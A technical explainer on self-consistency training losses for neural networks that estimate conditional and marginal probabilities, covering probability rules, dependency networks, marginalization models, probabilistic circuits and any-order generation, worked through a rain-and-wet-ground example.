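# Self-consistency training losses for networks that estimate conditional and marginal probabilities

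## One network, many probability questions, one joint distribution

A self-consistency loss is a term in a neural network's training objective that grows when the network's probability estimates contradict one another. It needs no labelled answers because the laws of probability determine how the estimates must relate, and any departure counts as an error, whichever estimate is wrong. Researchers apply such losses to networks that estimate many probabilities involving the same variables, such as the chance of rain, the chance of wet ground after rain, and the chance that it has rained when the ground is wet.

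The answers to questions like these come from a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values that the variables can take. Rain and wet ground have four combinations, so their joint distribution is a list of four numbers that add up to one. A marginal distribution covers only some of the variables, such as P(wet). A conditional distribution covers some variables given known values of others, such as P(wet given rain). A query is one such question put to a network.

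Every marginal and conditional probability can be computed from the joint distribution by adding and dividing. The adding soon becomes slow. Twenty yes-or-no variables have just over a million combinations, and computing the probability of "yes" for one variable means summing the probabilities of half of them. An amortized estimator avoids this sum by training a network once, after which each query takes only a forward pass, a single run from input to output. However, the answers are no longer guaranteed to be coherent, that is, to be derivable from one joint distribution, because the forward pass for one query does not constrain the answer to another.

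### The rules that link queries

The sum rule gives the marginal of one variable by adding up the joint over all values of the other: p(a) = Σ_b p(a, b). The product rule splits a joint probability into a marginal and a conditional, in either order: p(a, b) = p(b) p(a given b) = p(a) p(b given a). Dividing by p(a) yields Bayes' rule, p(b given a) = p(b) p(a given b) / p(a), which reverses the conditional. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) gives the textbook treatment, in which a conditional is the joint divided by a marginal, and the marginal comes from the joint by the sum rule. All three rules therefore hold automatically for probabilities computed from one joint, and can fail only for probabilities obtained some other way.

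Suppose a network returns five answers about a garden: P(rain) = 0.3, P(wet given rain) = 0.9, P(wet given no rain) = 0.2, P(wet) = 0.5 and P(rain given wet) = 0.6. The first three determine the whole joint distribution, and the last two are inconsistent with it, though each answer looks reasonable alone. Rain with wet ground has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and wet ground without rain has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so P(wet) should be 0.41, not 0.5. By Bayes' rule, P(rain given wet) should then be 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66, not 0.6.

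The residual measures such a violation as the difference between the logarithms of the two sides. For the sum rule it is ln(0.41 / 0.5) = −0.20. For the product rule, starting with rain gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and starting with wet ground gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the residual is ln(0.27 / 0.30) = −0.11. Logarithms capture relative error, so 0.001 against 0.002 counts as much as 0.3 against 0.6, which matters when the event is rare. The gap between 0.66 and 0.6 has a residual of 0.09, which equals the product-rule residual minus the sum-rule residual, because a joint over two yes-or-no variables has three free numbers and so five answers can be inconsistent in only two independent ways.

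Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* that the product rule is stricter than the sum rule. If both orders agree for every pair of values, then p(b) p(a given b) = p(a) p(b given a). Summing this equation over all b gives the sum rule, because the probabilities p(b given a) add up to one and the right side becomes p(a). But a network can satisfy the sum rule and still violate the product rule. In the garden example, changing P(wet) to 0.41 repairs the sum rule, but the two orders still give 0.27 and 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.246.

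Two contradictory answers cannot both be right, so a violation also sets a lower bound on the network's error. Klötergens and colleagues state this bound in terms of the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For P(wet), that distance is 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09. Its square cannot exceed the sum of the direct answer's error and the error of the joint built by chaining P(rain) with the conditionals. Each error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average log-loss in excess of the lowest achievable. The two errors in the garden example therefore add up to at least 0.0081, whatever the true probabilities are. The bound is weak and does not show where the mistake is. For a system meant to report probabilities of harm, such as the guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal, a contradiction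 of this size means that a threshold of 0.45 could block or permit the same action, depending on which of two equivalent calculations supplied the number.

### Why separately fitted answers drift apart

Probabilities computed from a single table of counts are always consistent with each other. Suppose a gardener records 100 days, of which 27 were rainy and wet, 3 rainy and dry, 14 rainless and wet, and 56 rainless and dry. Every marginal and conditional probability is a ratio of sums of these counts, so the probabilities are consistent even if the 100 days were unrepresentative. A network doesn't compute its answers from such a table. Each query is a different input, and ordinary training scores each output against data without comparing outputs with each other, so the answers can be inconsistent.

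In principle, the usual training loss could be enough to make the network's answers coherent. The loss is strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution minimizes it, and the true conditionals and marginals are consistent with each other. A network that learned every answer perfectly would therefore be coherent, so any incoherence comes from ordinary errors in its answers.

Limited data can make separately fitted conditional distributions inconsistent. Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2000), in *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*, fitted one conditional distribution per variable, each independently of the rest. They expected the results to be inconsistent unless the right model was among the candidates, the search found it, and the data were essentially infinite. *General Dependency Networks* (2000), a chapter of the same group's journal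 article, describes how a contradiction can arise with only two variables. The procedure that fits p(x₁ given x₂) may discard x₂ as uninformative, while the one that fits p(x₂ given x₁) keeps x₁. Then x₁ helps to predict x₂, but x₂ does not help to predict x₁, which no joint distribution allows. The chapter adds that strong contradictions should be rare in large datasets if the models are flexible enough, because all the conditionals then approximate the same underlying joint distribution.

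That proviso is hard to meet when one network must estimate all the probabilities. An any-order autoregressive model predicts any variable from any subset of the others. In *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2022) counted N × 2^(N−1) different one-variable conditionals for N variables. That is 4 for the two variables in the garden example and more than 10 million for twenty variables, all computed with the same weights. The same joint probability has one factorization for each order of the variables, so the conditionals overlap. Shih and colleagues argue that learning so many of them with limited capacity can worsen the fit of individual ones.

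A network's architecture can also make its predictions inconsistent. One network in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) predicts the outputs at several test points together, and the points influence one another through attention. Adding a single point to the query can drastically change the network's predictions for the others. This violates the sum rule, because leaving a variable out of the query should be equivalent to summing over its values.

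Tabular foundation models show most clearly how large the contradictions get in practice. These are transformers that take a training table and one new row as input and output a distribution for a column missing from that row. Klötergens and colleagues tested six of them on ten classification datasets, and tested the four that output full distributions over numbers on seven regression datasets. Every model violated the sum rule and the product rule on every dataset. In one test, they predicted the quality of a bottle of wine without giving its colour, then compared the result with the mixture of the predictions for red and for white, weighted by the model's own probabilities for the two colours. The two distributions were visibly different. TabFM, the most consistent classifier of the six, had an average sum-rule distance of 0.03 on a dataset of diamonds, but a distance of 0.76 on the worst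 row. More accurate models were not reliably more consistent.

Some of this gap may arise because the direct query drops the colour column from the training table as well as from the new row. Even an ideal Bayesian reasoner could predict differently after seeing a smaller table. The lower bound on the error still holds, because the true distribution does not depend on which columns a model has seen.

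### When conditionals fit a single joint

Statisticians had worked on compatibility long before such networks existed. Two families of conditionals, a(x given y) and b(y given x), are compatible if some joint distribution has both of them as its conditionals. The standard criterion is a theorem that Barry Arnold and James Press published in 1989, and which Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001), in *Conditionally Specified Distributions*, restate. A joint exists if and only if a and b are positive for exactly the same pairs (x, y), and on those pairs their ratio factors as

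a(x given y) / b(y given x) = u(x) v(y),

where u has a finite total. The reason is short. In a genuine joint the ratio equals p(x) / p(y), so u must be the marginal of x up to a constant. The condition of a finite total matters only for variables with infinitely many values. Arnold and colleagues give a case in which the ratio is y / x, which factors perfectly well, but 1/x has an infinite integral over the positive numbers and no proper joint exists.

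Testing the garden example also requires P(rain given dry). For wet ground, the ratio a / b is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 with rain and 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 without. If the network returns 0.04 for P(rain given dry), the ratio for dry ground is 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4 with rain and 0.96 / 0.8 = 1.2 without. In both cases the ratio without rain is three times the ratio with rain, so the ratio factors, with u in the proportion 1 to 3. The conditionals are therefore compatible, and their joint has P(rain) = 0.25 and P(wet) = 0.375, which differ from the network's direct answers of 0.3 and 0.5. If the network had instead returned 0.10 for P(rain given dry), the ratios for dry ground would have been 1 and 1.125, and no joint would have fitted the conditionals.

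With more variables, the corresponding set contains the conditional distribution of each variable given all the others. If these conditionals are compatible and strictly positive, they determine the joint distribution. When two combinations of values differ in only one variable, the ratio of their joint probabilities equals the ratio of that variable's conditional probabilities, because the probability of the other variables' values cancels. Changing one variable at a time leads from any combination to any other, so these ratios determine all the joint probabilities up to a common factor, and requiring them to sum to one fixes that factor. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) uses the general formula, the Hammersley–Clifford–Besag construction, which starts from an arbitrary combination called the pivot.

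In the garden example, the pivot is "no rain, dry", with weight 1. Wet ground without rain then has weight 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Rain with wet ground has weight 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.375, and rain with dry ground has weight 0.04 / 0.96 = 0.042. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.667 gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.025, which is again the joint distribution with P(rain) = 0.25.

Positivity matters because zero-probability combinations can split the possible ones into regions that the conditionals don't connect. Arnold and colleagues describe two variables that are always either both negative or both positive. The conditionals determine the distribution within each region, but not how much of the total probability each region holds. Coarser conditionals are also insufficient with three or more variables, because conditioning each variable on only one other at a time gives information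 only about pairs. When every combination has positive probability, a network's conditionals for each variable given all the others determine the joint, so any marginal it also outputs either matches that joint or contradicts it.

### Dependency networks

Heckerman and colleagues accepted the contradictions. Their dependency network is a collection of conditionals, one for each variable given the others, that need not come from a single joint distribution, so any off-the-shelf classifier can learn each conditional separately. One of their applications was product recommendation, where a shop needs only the probability that a customer wants an item given everything else in the basket. The network answers this with one conditional, so it has no second answer to reconcile with the first.

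Users who want a joint distribution can get one by sampling. They start from arbitrary values and repeatedly visit the variables in a fixed order, redrawing each from its conditional. With finitely many values and positive conditionals, the process converges to a unique joint distribution. *Definition and Basic Properties* (2000), another chapter of the journal article, describes two properties of this procedure as disturbing. The resulting joint will probably contradict many of the conditionals that produced it, and it depends on the visiting order. For example, if the conditional for x₂ depends on x₁ but the conditional for x₁ does not depend on x₂, the two variables come out dependent when x₁ is drawn first and independent when x₂ is drawn first.

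In *Probabilistic Inference With Real Data* (2000), the group measured the effect of this incoherence by comparing dependency networks with Bayesian networks, which define one joint distribution by multiplying conditionals along a graph without cycles. On surveys and television-viewing records, the difference was at most 0.004 bits per variable. The dependency networks did worst on images of the handwritten digit 2, where they were 0.042 bits per variable behind. The paper describes this as a 3% lower probability per case, but the score is divided by the number of variables, so the 3% applies to each of the 64 pixels and compounds to a factor of about six for a whole image. Incoherence does not explain the whole gap, since the dependency networks also had more parameters to estimate from the same 700 images.

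Averages like these can hide problems with unusual queries. *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026) shows that sampling with some variables held fixed produces a separate distribution for each query, and that these distributions don't share a single joint distribution. According to the paper, this doesn't matter to someone who has only one query. The paper also finds that answers conditioned on rare events may be inaccurate, because those events have little weight in the average error that its analysis keeps small.

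### Penalizing contradictions or ruling them out

A consistency penalty tries to reduce the contradictions during training. It is a loss term that measures how far several answers violate a law of probability, most simply as a squared residual: 0.039 for the sum rule in the garden and 0.011 for the product rule. Training adds it to an anchor loss, the ordinary data-fitting loss that ties the network to the right distribution:

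total loss = anchor loss + λ × average squared residual.

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, and training averages the penalty over queries drawn from a query distribution. The anchor is necessary because a network can satisfy every rule exactly by answering 0.5 to all five questions about the garden, without having learned anything about rain.

The penalty also doesn't determine which of the network's answers should change. Each joint distribution below keeps three of the five answers and changes the other two.

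| | P(rain) | P(wet given rain) | P(wet given no rain) | P(wet) | P(rain given wet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answers | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Keep P(rain) and both conditionals for wet | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Keep both marginals and P(rain given wet) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Keep all three conditionals | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

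Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* that a set of contradictory answers has no "best" coherent joint distribution until someone decides how much each query counts. They look for the joint whose conditionals have the smallest weighted average distance from those of a fixed model. Even when that distance is zero, the joint is only guaranteed to match the model on queries with positive weight. Similarly, a self-consistency penalty doesn't cover queries that training never draws.

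Some evidence suggests that reducing contradictions can improve a network's answers. Torroba Hennigen and Kim took BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, and for pairs of words computed the joint distribution whose conditionals were closest to BERT's. On image captions, with the smaller BERT and randomly chosen word pairs, these new conditionals predicted single words better than BERT's own. Perplexity (lower is better) fell from 11.2 to 10.8. On news articles it rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.0. The researchers made this correction after training and suggested a training penalty only as a next step.

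The alternative to a penalty is a model that computes every answer from one joint distribution, which guarantees that its answers are coherent, even for queries it was not trained on. Probabilistic circuits do this with layers of sums and products, arranged so that the circuit can compute marginals exactly without listing all the combinations. Such models are less flexible or need more computation. A penalty leaves the choice of architecture open but does not guarantee coherence.

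A design can also satisfy one rule and break another. Conditional neural processes, which predict unknown points of a function from a set of observed ones, treat the predictions at different points as independent. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) explains that the sum rule then holds trivially, since dropping one factor from a product leaves the others unchanged. But if the points were independent, observing one would not change the prediction at another, and the network does change that prediction once the point joins the observed set. Klötergens and colleagues propose both routes for tabular models, a penalty during pretraining or an architecture restricted to coherent joint distributions, but leave open whether either can achieve consistency without losing expressive power.

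## Marginalization consistency in any-order models

An any-order autoregressive model computes the joint probability of any set of variables by multiplying conditionals. For a partly visible image, it multiplies the probability of one visible pixel by the probability of a second given the first, and so on for the remaining visible pixels. Its input has a slot for every variable, and a special symbol marks unknown values, so the same weights can handle any subset. But each factor conditions on a different subset, so each needs its own forward pass. A complete black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 passes, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072.

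*Generative Marginalization Models* (Liu, Ramadge and Adams, 2024) added a network that outputs the marginal probability of any subset of variables in a single pass. Because no dataset contains these probabilities as labels, the training signal comes from a consistency penalty that ties the network's outputs to one another and to the conditionals.

### The sum rule, one variable at a time

The marginal network, M, takes the same kind of input. With four binary variables, M(0, ?, 1, ?) is its estimate of the probability that the first is 0 and the third is 1, whatever the other two are. If the input specifies all four values, the output is an estimate of their joint probability. M(?, ?, ?, ?) should equal 1, because every possible outcome matches an input with no specified values.

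The sum rule requires M(0, ?, 1, ?) to equal the sum of M(0, a, 1, b) over all four combinations of a and b. Such sums double in length with every further unknown, so Liu and colleagues remove one unknown at a time:

M(0, ?, 1, ?) = M(0, 0, 1, ?) + M(0, 1, 1, ?).

If every equation of this kind holds, applying them repeatedly yields the full sum rule. The right side of each equation takes K forward passes, one for each value the variable can have. This is manageable for a binary variable, which needs two passes, but a colour channel has 256 levels, so one equation for one image would take 256 passes.

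The conditionals avoid this cost. Liu and colleagues keep an ordinary any-order autoregressive model as a conditional network, C, and use it to break the equation into K smaller ones:

M(earlier) × C(next given earlier) = M(earlier, next).

Here "earlier" is any set of variables with known values, and "next" is one particular value of one more variable. Each equation needs two passes through M and one through C. The split loses nothing, because the K product-rule equations together imply the one-variable sum rule. The loss is the squared residual:

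consistency error = [ln M(earlier) + ln C(next given earlier) − ln M(earlier, next)]².

In the garden example, suppose M assigns 0.3 to rain and 0.25 to rain and wet ground together, while C assigns 0.9 to wet ground given rain. The residual is ln(0.3 × 0.9 / 0.25) = 0.077, and its square is 0.006.

The garden's two variables have 12 such equations, and 100 yes-or-no variables have about 3 × 10⁴⁹. Training therefore samples the equations. It draws a data point, a random order of the variables and a position in that order, then penalizes any mismatch between the two sides of the equation these determine.

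The same equation appears in generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects step by step, producing each finished object with probability proportional to a given reward. If each step fills in one variable and the order is uniformly random, the detailed-balance condition for GFlowNets is the same equation, where M is the flow through a partly built object (up to a constant factor) and C is the policy that picks the next value.

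### Conditionals first, marginals second

Training M by maximizing the likelihood it assigns to the data, with the penalty included, fails because M's outputs need not add up to one. Adding a positive constant c to every log output raises the log-likelihood of every data point by c but leaves every residual unchanged, since c appears on both sides of the equation. The objective therefore has no maximum.

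Fixing M(?, …, ?) at 1 closes only part of the loophole, because M can still inflate its log outputs by c/D as each of the D variables becomes known. The average squared residual is then c²/D², so with a penalty weight λ the net gain is c − λc²/D², which is largest at c = D²/(2λ). For passages of 250 characters and λ = 100, this inflation is 312 nats (natural-log units). The any-order model that Liu and colleagues trained gives such passages a log probability of about −256 nats, so the optimum would assign ordinary text a probability above one. In their experiments, direct maximization was slow and unstable, and it favoured likelihood at the expense of consistency.

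Their solution trains the two networks in separate stages, neither of which maximizes M's output. The first stage trains C alone on the usual log loss, which cannot fall without limit because C's probabilities add up to one. The second stage freezes C and trains M to minimize the consistency error, so that M distils the marginals from the conditionals. Because the anchor loss and the penalty act on different networks at different times, there is no λ to tune. The second stage is also short. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it took 25 passes through the data, compared with 800 for the first stage.

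Proposition 1 of the paper states that the two stages solve the original constrained problem. Suppose that all the equations hold. Chaining them from the empty input to a complete one gives

ln M(x) = the sum of ln C(next given earlier) along any order,

so M's likelihood equals C's and can be maximized without M. The best-fitting distribution is a genuine joint distribution, whose own marginals and conditionals satisfy every equation, so imposing the equations costs no likelihood. What remains is an assumption that both networks are universal approximators, able to come as close as necessary to any function. The first stage can then find the right conditionals, and the second has a solution with zero error, which must be the matching marginals up to a common factor.

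That assumption matters a lot, because a real C's conditionals tend to contradict each other. In the garden example, the conditionals gave rain with wet ground a probability of 0.27 in one order and 0.30 in the other. M has only one output for that combination, so it cannot match both. With M's other outputs held fixed, the squared log error is smallest at the geometric mean, 0.285. The contradiction remains in C because the second stage never updates C.

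Shih and colleagues address the contradictions in the conditionals themselves. Their variant always splits off the highest-numbered variable of a query first, which leaves one chain for every subset. Four variables then need 15 conditionals instead of 32, and training concentrates on those that the chains use most often. The model can no longer give two values for the same joint probability, because it uses only one order. The sum rule can still fail. The chain for variables 1 and 3 uses p(x₃ given x₁), the chain for all three uses p(x₂ given x₁) and p(x₃ given x₁, x₂), and nothing makes the second chain, summed over x₂, equal the first. A query also still takes one pass per variable.

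### Speed, fit and the size of the errors

Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of model that can answer any marginal query: their own, an any-order model that chains conditionals, and probabilistic circuits. The comparison used Binary MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet32 (shrunken photographs), and text8 (Wikipedia text reduced to a 27-character alphabet). They measured fit by average log loss in bits per pixel value or character, where lower is better.

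| Dataset | Fit, both neural models | Fit, circuit | Time per batch, chain | Time per batch, M | Correlation, chain | Correlation, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary MNIST | 0.146 | 0.187 | 132 s | 0.018 s | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.88 | 3.87 | 2,401 s | 0.495 s | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet32 | 3.60 | 4.06 | 4,995 s | 1.243 s | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| text8 | 1.48 | – | 41.4 s | 0.005 s | 0.987 | 0.945 |

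The marginal network is 4,000 to 8,000 times faster than the chain. The identical fit of the two neural models provides little evidence about M, because Liu and colleagues computed it with C, which they trained in the same way as the any-order model. On MNIST they also scored test images with M and got a similar likelihood. The main evidence for M's marginals is the correlations.

These are Pearson correlations between a model's log probabilities and those of the best-fitting model, here the chained conditionals. The entry for the chained conditionals compares two random orders. A correlation does not change if every estimate is too high by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive factor. For example, in the paper, a faster kind of any-order model, which fills in several variables per pass, reached a high correlation on ImageNet32 after a few passes, although its values were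 "quite off".

The choice of test items made a high correlation easier to reach. For text8, Liu and colleagues erased between 50 and 200 characters of a passage and had the model refill the gaps, so the results ranged from nearly intact to badly garbled. They then screened each batch of 16 so that the log-likelihoods of any two items differed by at least 10 nats for text8 and the colour images, and by at least 5 for MNIST. Sixteen values at least 10 nats apart have a standard deviation of at least 46. With that spread, independent errors with a standard deviation of 16 nats would still give a correlation of 0.945, and errors of 9 nats would give 0.98. An error of 16 nats is a factor of about nine million in probability. M can evidently rank items that differ greatly in likelihood, but these correlations are compatible with large errors in the probabilities.

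The direct measurements are more informative, though there are few of them. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32, the consistency error averaged about 0.3 in log probability, or a factor of 1.35, compared with an average loss of 2.0 nats per pixel value on CIFAR-10. For three refilled MNIST digits, the paper reports estimates from M of −54.5, −60.5 and −106.5, against averages over many chains of −57.5, −63.4 and −108.6. M's estimates were two to three nats too high, which makes the images 8 to 20 times too probable.

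A three-nat error of this kind, spread evenly over 784 pixels, leaves a residual of 0.004 per step, which is 0.000015 when squared. A penalty on single steps can therefore be almost zero while the probability of a whole image is substantially wrong.

A synthetic experiment shows the drift. Liu and colleagues encoded points on a checkerboard as strings of 32 bits and trained M without C, which is feasible when K is 2. They maximized M's own likelihood, the objective they avoid elsewhere. M's marginals matched the sums of its joint probabilities with a penalty weight of 10,000 but were off by a constant with a weight of 100. The formula above gives the same pattern, with an inflation of 0.05 nats for the larger weight and 5 nats for the smaller.

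Liu and colleagues point out that such a shift does not harm sampling. To draw the next variable, they divide M's output for each value by the total over all values, and the constant cancels. It also cancels when comparing two items in which the same variables are known. If the inflation grows with the number of known variables, as in the calculation above, it does not cancel when comparing an image with 100 visible pixels to one with 700.

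### Circuits and the price of exact coherence

A probabilistic circuit, being coherent by design, has no such drift. Its leaves are distributions over single variables. A product node multiplies children that have no variables in common, and a sum node takes a weighted average of children that cover the same variables. A circuit for the garden could be

0.3 × [rain] × [wet 0.9, dry 0.1] + 0.7 × [no rain] × [wet 0.2, dry 0.8].

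Setting the weather leaves to 1 removes the weather from a query. The circuit then returns 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for wet ground, as the sum rule requires. This works because the sum over the weather can be moved inside the weighted average, where it affects only one factor in each product. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* notes that the time for an exact answer grows only polynomially with the circuit's size.

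On binary MNIST, the circuit took 0.015 seconds, about as long as M, so the drawback of exact coherence was a poorer fit. The difference of 0.041 bits per pixel adds up to 32 bits per image, which means the neural models assigned a typical test image about four billion times the probability that the circuit did. The circuit's log probabilities also had a correlation of only 0.75 with the chain's. Because a circuit is always coherent, this low correlation reflects its poorer fit.

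The ImageNet32 comparison overstates the circuit's performance. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang et al., 2025) lists the circuit's score of 4.06 among results for images put through a lossy colour conversion, which discards some of the information to be predicted. The paper's own larger circuit scored 4.01 on such images but 4.62 with a lossless conversion, about one bit per value worse than the neural models' 3.60. The circuit's answers are coherent, but it splits each image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and models pixels in different patches as independent.

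Circuits now model text almost as well as the marginalization model does. Zhang and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a type of circuit that passes information along the text through a hidden state. They replaced its dense table of transition weights with a product of sparse matrices, which let them raise the number of hidden states from about 33,000 to about 524,000. The score on text8 fell from 1.69 bits per character for the dense version to 1.57. An earlier circuit scored 2.60, and the marginalization model scored 1.48.

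Neural models have improved as well. Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks, are any-order autoregressive models, as *DUEL* (2026) explains. *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 1.424 bits on text8 for its own masked model and lists another at 1.39 or less. These scores are typically upper bounds on the loss, because the exact likelihood of a passage sums over too many orders to compute, so researchers average the log loss over random orders. A circuit's score is exact, so the true gap may be larger than the 0.15 to 0.18 bits calculated from these scores.

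The gap widens with the vocabulary. On a news corpus split into 8,192 word pieces, Zhang and colleagues' circuit had a perplexity of 190, while a diffusion model reached 40 or less. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*. A circuit predicts the next word with a weighted average of a limited number of fixed distributions, so it can never give a word a higher probability than the highest that any of those distributions gives it. A Transformer adds up scores and exponentiates them, which produces sharp predictions far more easily. When the researchers gave a hidden Markov model a Transformer-style output layer, it performed about as well as a small Transformer on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, but not on a larger sample of Wikipedia. The modified model can no longer compute exact marginals, because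 sums can't be moved inside exponentiated scores as they can inside a weighted average.

Zhao and colleagues' other explanation is that a fixed tree usually determines which groups of variables each product in a circuit combines, whereas a Transformer's attention adapts to the input. The circuits came close to the Transformer when the pattern of dependence between variables matched the tree, but did much worse when the pattern varied from case to case. More flexible circuits can represent more distributions, but training them effectively is an open problem.

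Some of the gap may come from training rather than from requiring coherence. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, measured how much information their circuits carried from one part of an ImageNet32 crop to the rest. With 2,048 hidden states, the maximum is 11 bits. The trained circuits carried 3.6 bits on average, while the researchers estimate that the images contain at least 8.4. Doubling the number of states raises the maximum by one bit but increased the information carried by only 0.23 bits. Using early measurements to choose between random starting points improved the final fit, so at least some of the unused capacity is recoverable.

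### Training from an energy function

In some problems there are no data, only a formula for the relative probability f(x) of each configuration. In physics, for example, a configuration of atoms with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E / temperature). Training then minimizes the average of ln M(x) − ln f(x) over samples from the model, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model to the target up to a constant. Each update lowers the probability of samples for which this difference is above average and raises it for the rest.

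A model with only conditionals needs D passes to draw a sample and another D to compute its likelihood. When data are available, training can pick one factor at random, because the log loss is a sum over factors. Without data, the gradient multiplies two such sums, and estimating each from a single factor makes the gradient extremely noisy. Liu and colleagues tried this on an Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. With 100 sites, the result was 24.84 bits per site, compared with 1 for fair coin flips.

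M provides the likelihood in one pass. Fitting the conditionals first would require the long chains again, so both networks train together:

total loss = divergence between M and f + λ × average consistency error.

The samples come from C, which repeatedly redraws a block of variables given the others. Because M scores these samples, the gradient is biased when M and C disagree, unless importance weights correct for the difference. Unlike in the two-stage scheme, the penalty also updates the conditionals. The runaway inflation does not recur, because the divergence rises when M exceeds its target. In the checkerboard experiment, a penalty weight of 100 left only a small discrepancy with this method, whereas it left a constant shift under maximum likelihood.

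On the 100-site Ising model, the marginalization model scored 0.80 bits per site, close to 0.79 for an autoregressive model with one fixed order and 0.78 for a GFlowNet. It computed a likelihood in 0.0004 seconds, compared with 0.53 seconds for the fixed-order model. With 900 sites, the marginalization model scored 0.83, while both other models ran out of graphics memory.

The larger model fits less well than that small change suggests. Leaving out the unknown constant and dividing the reported divergences by the number of sites gives −0.778 for the marginalization model at 100 sites and −0.762 at 900 (lower is better). Coin flips score −0.693, and the fixed-order model reached −0.786 on the smaller grid. The best achievable value per site should hardly depend on the size of this grid, because the spins interact weakly and a field favours one direction. On that assumption, the marginalization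 model achieved about nine tenths of the possible improvement over coin flips at 100 sites and about three quarters at 900.

Du, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Lattice Thermodynamics*, applied the method to harder physical systems. They kept the loss, with λ = 100, and gave the networks the temperature and field as inputs so that one model covers a range of conditions. One test case was a copper–gold alloy with 16 sites, small enough to list all 65,536 configurations and compute the exact free energy, which is minus the temperature times the logarithm of the normalizing constant. The model matched the exact values almost perfectly.

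The difficulties appeared near phase transitions. Below a critical temperature, the spins of an Ising model settle into a mostly-up or a mostly-down state, and a good model has to produce both in the right proportions. On a 20 by 20 grid, the free energies from Du and colleagues' model were close to the reference values above that temperature but less accurate near and below it. The model produced both states, but its samples had the wrong distributions of energy and of upward spins. Samples were more reliable under most conditions when a model trained on a 15 by 15 grid generated them and the conditional network then extended them outwards site by site, without further training.

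On the 64-site version of the alloy, the marginalization model reproduced all three ordered phases, while an any-order model without a marginal network missed much of one. However, the marginalization model was also a Transformer, while the other model was a simpler network that treats all sites alike. When Du and colleagues built a marginalization model from a graph neural network, which passes information only between nearby sites, it failed on the Ising grid at low temperatures. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the Transformer, which the marginal network made practical by reducing the memory needed for training.

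## Agreement between generation orders and between masked conditionals

An any-order model computes a joint probability by multiplying conditionals, and the result depends on the order in which it visits the variables. In the garden example, P(rain) × P(wet given rain) gave 0.27 and P(wet) × P(rain given wet) gave 0.30. Removing this contradiction requires changing the conditionals, so fitting a marginal network to them after training is not enough.

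This problem matters most for text, where a masked diffusion model can fill in its blanks in any order, and ten blanks allow 3.6 million orders.

### Comparing two orders

Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, breaks the disagreement between two orders into swaps of neighbouring variables. If S stands for everything already known, swapping the next two variables changes the log probability by

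order residual = ln p(a given S) + ln p(b given S, a) − ln p(b given S) − ln p(a given S, b).

Swapping an adjacent pair in the order leaves all other factors the same, because it doesn't affect what is known before or after the pair. Repeated swaps turn any order into any other, so the gap between two orders is the sum of the residuals from those swaps. Reversing a 100-word passage takes 4,950 swaps. Residuals of 0.01 would add up to about 50 nats if they all had the same sign, though in practice some will cancel. If all the probabilities are positive, the orders agree if and only if every residual is zero.

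The garden has one swap and four combinations of values. With 0.04 for P(rain given dry), the two orders give these joint distributions:

| | Rain first | Ground first | Order residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Rain, dry | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| No rain, wet | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| No rain, dry | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Kim shows that the average residual, weighted by the probabilities in one column, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two columns. Weighting by the rain-first column gives 0.020 here. The average is never negative, even though individual residuals can be.

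### Ordinary training never compares the orders

Training usually draws a random order and adds up the log losses of its factors. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) shows that with two variables, the loss is the average of the two orders' log losses. For a rainy day with wet ground, the two orders give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.30, so the loss is −½ (ln 0.27 + ln 0.30) = 1.257. The paper finds that masked diffusion has the same objective, and *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) gives the general form, an average of log-likelihoods over all orders. Each factor contributes its own log loss, so the gradient for one factor doesn't depend on the value of another. In the rainy-day example, training pushes both probabilities up, regardless of the gap between them.

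*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) points out that every order has the same lowest achievable loss, the entropy of the data. Any difference in loss between orders therefore comes from the network's errors. Some orders are harder to learn than others. The paper compares two copies of a small GPT-2 network trained on the same web text, one from left to right and the other in random orders. The random-order copy improved much more slowly at first.

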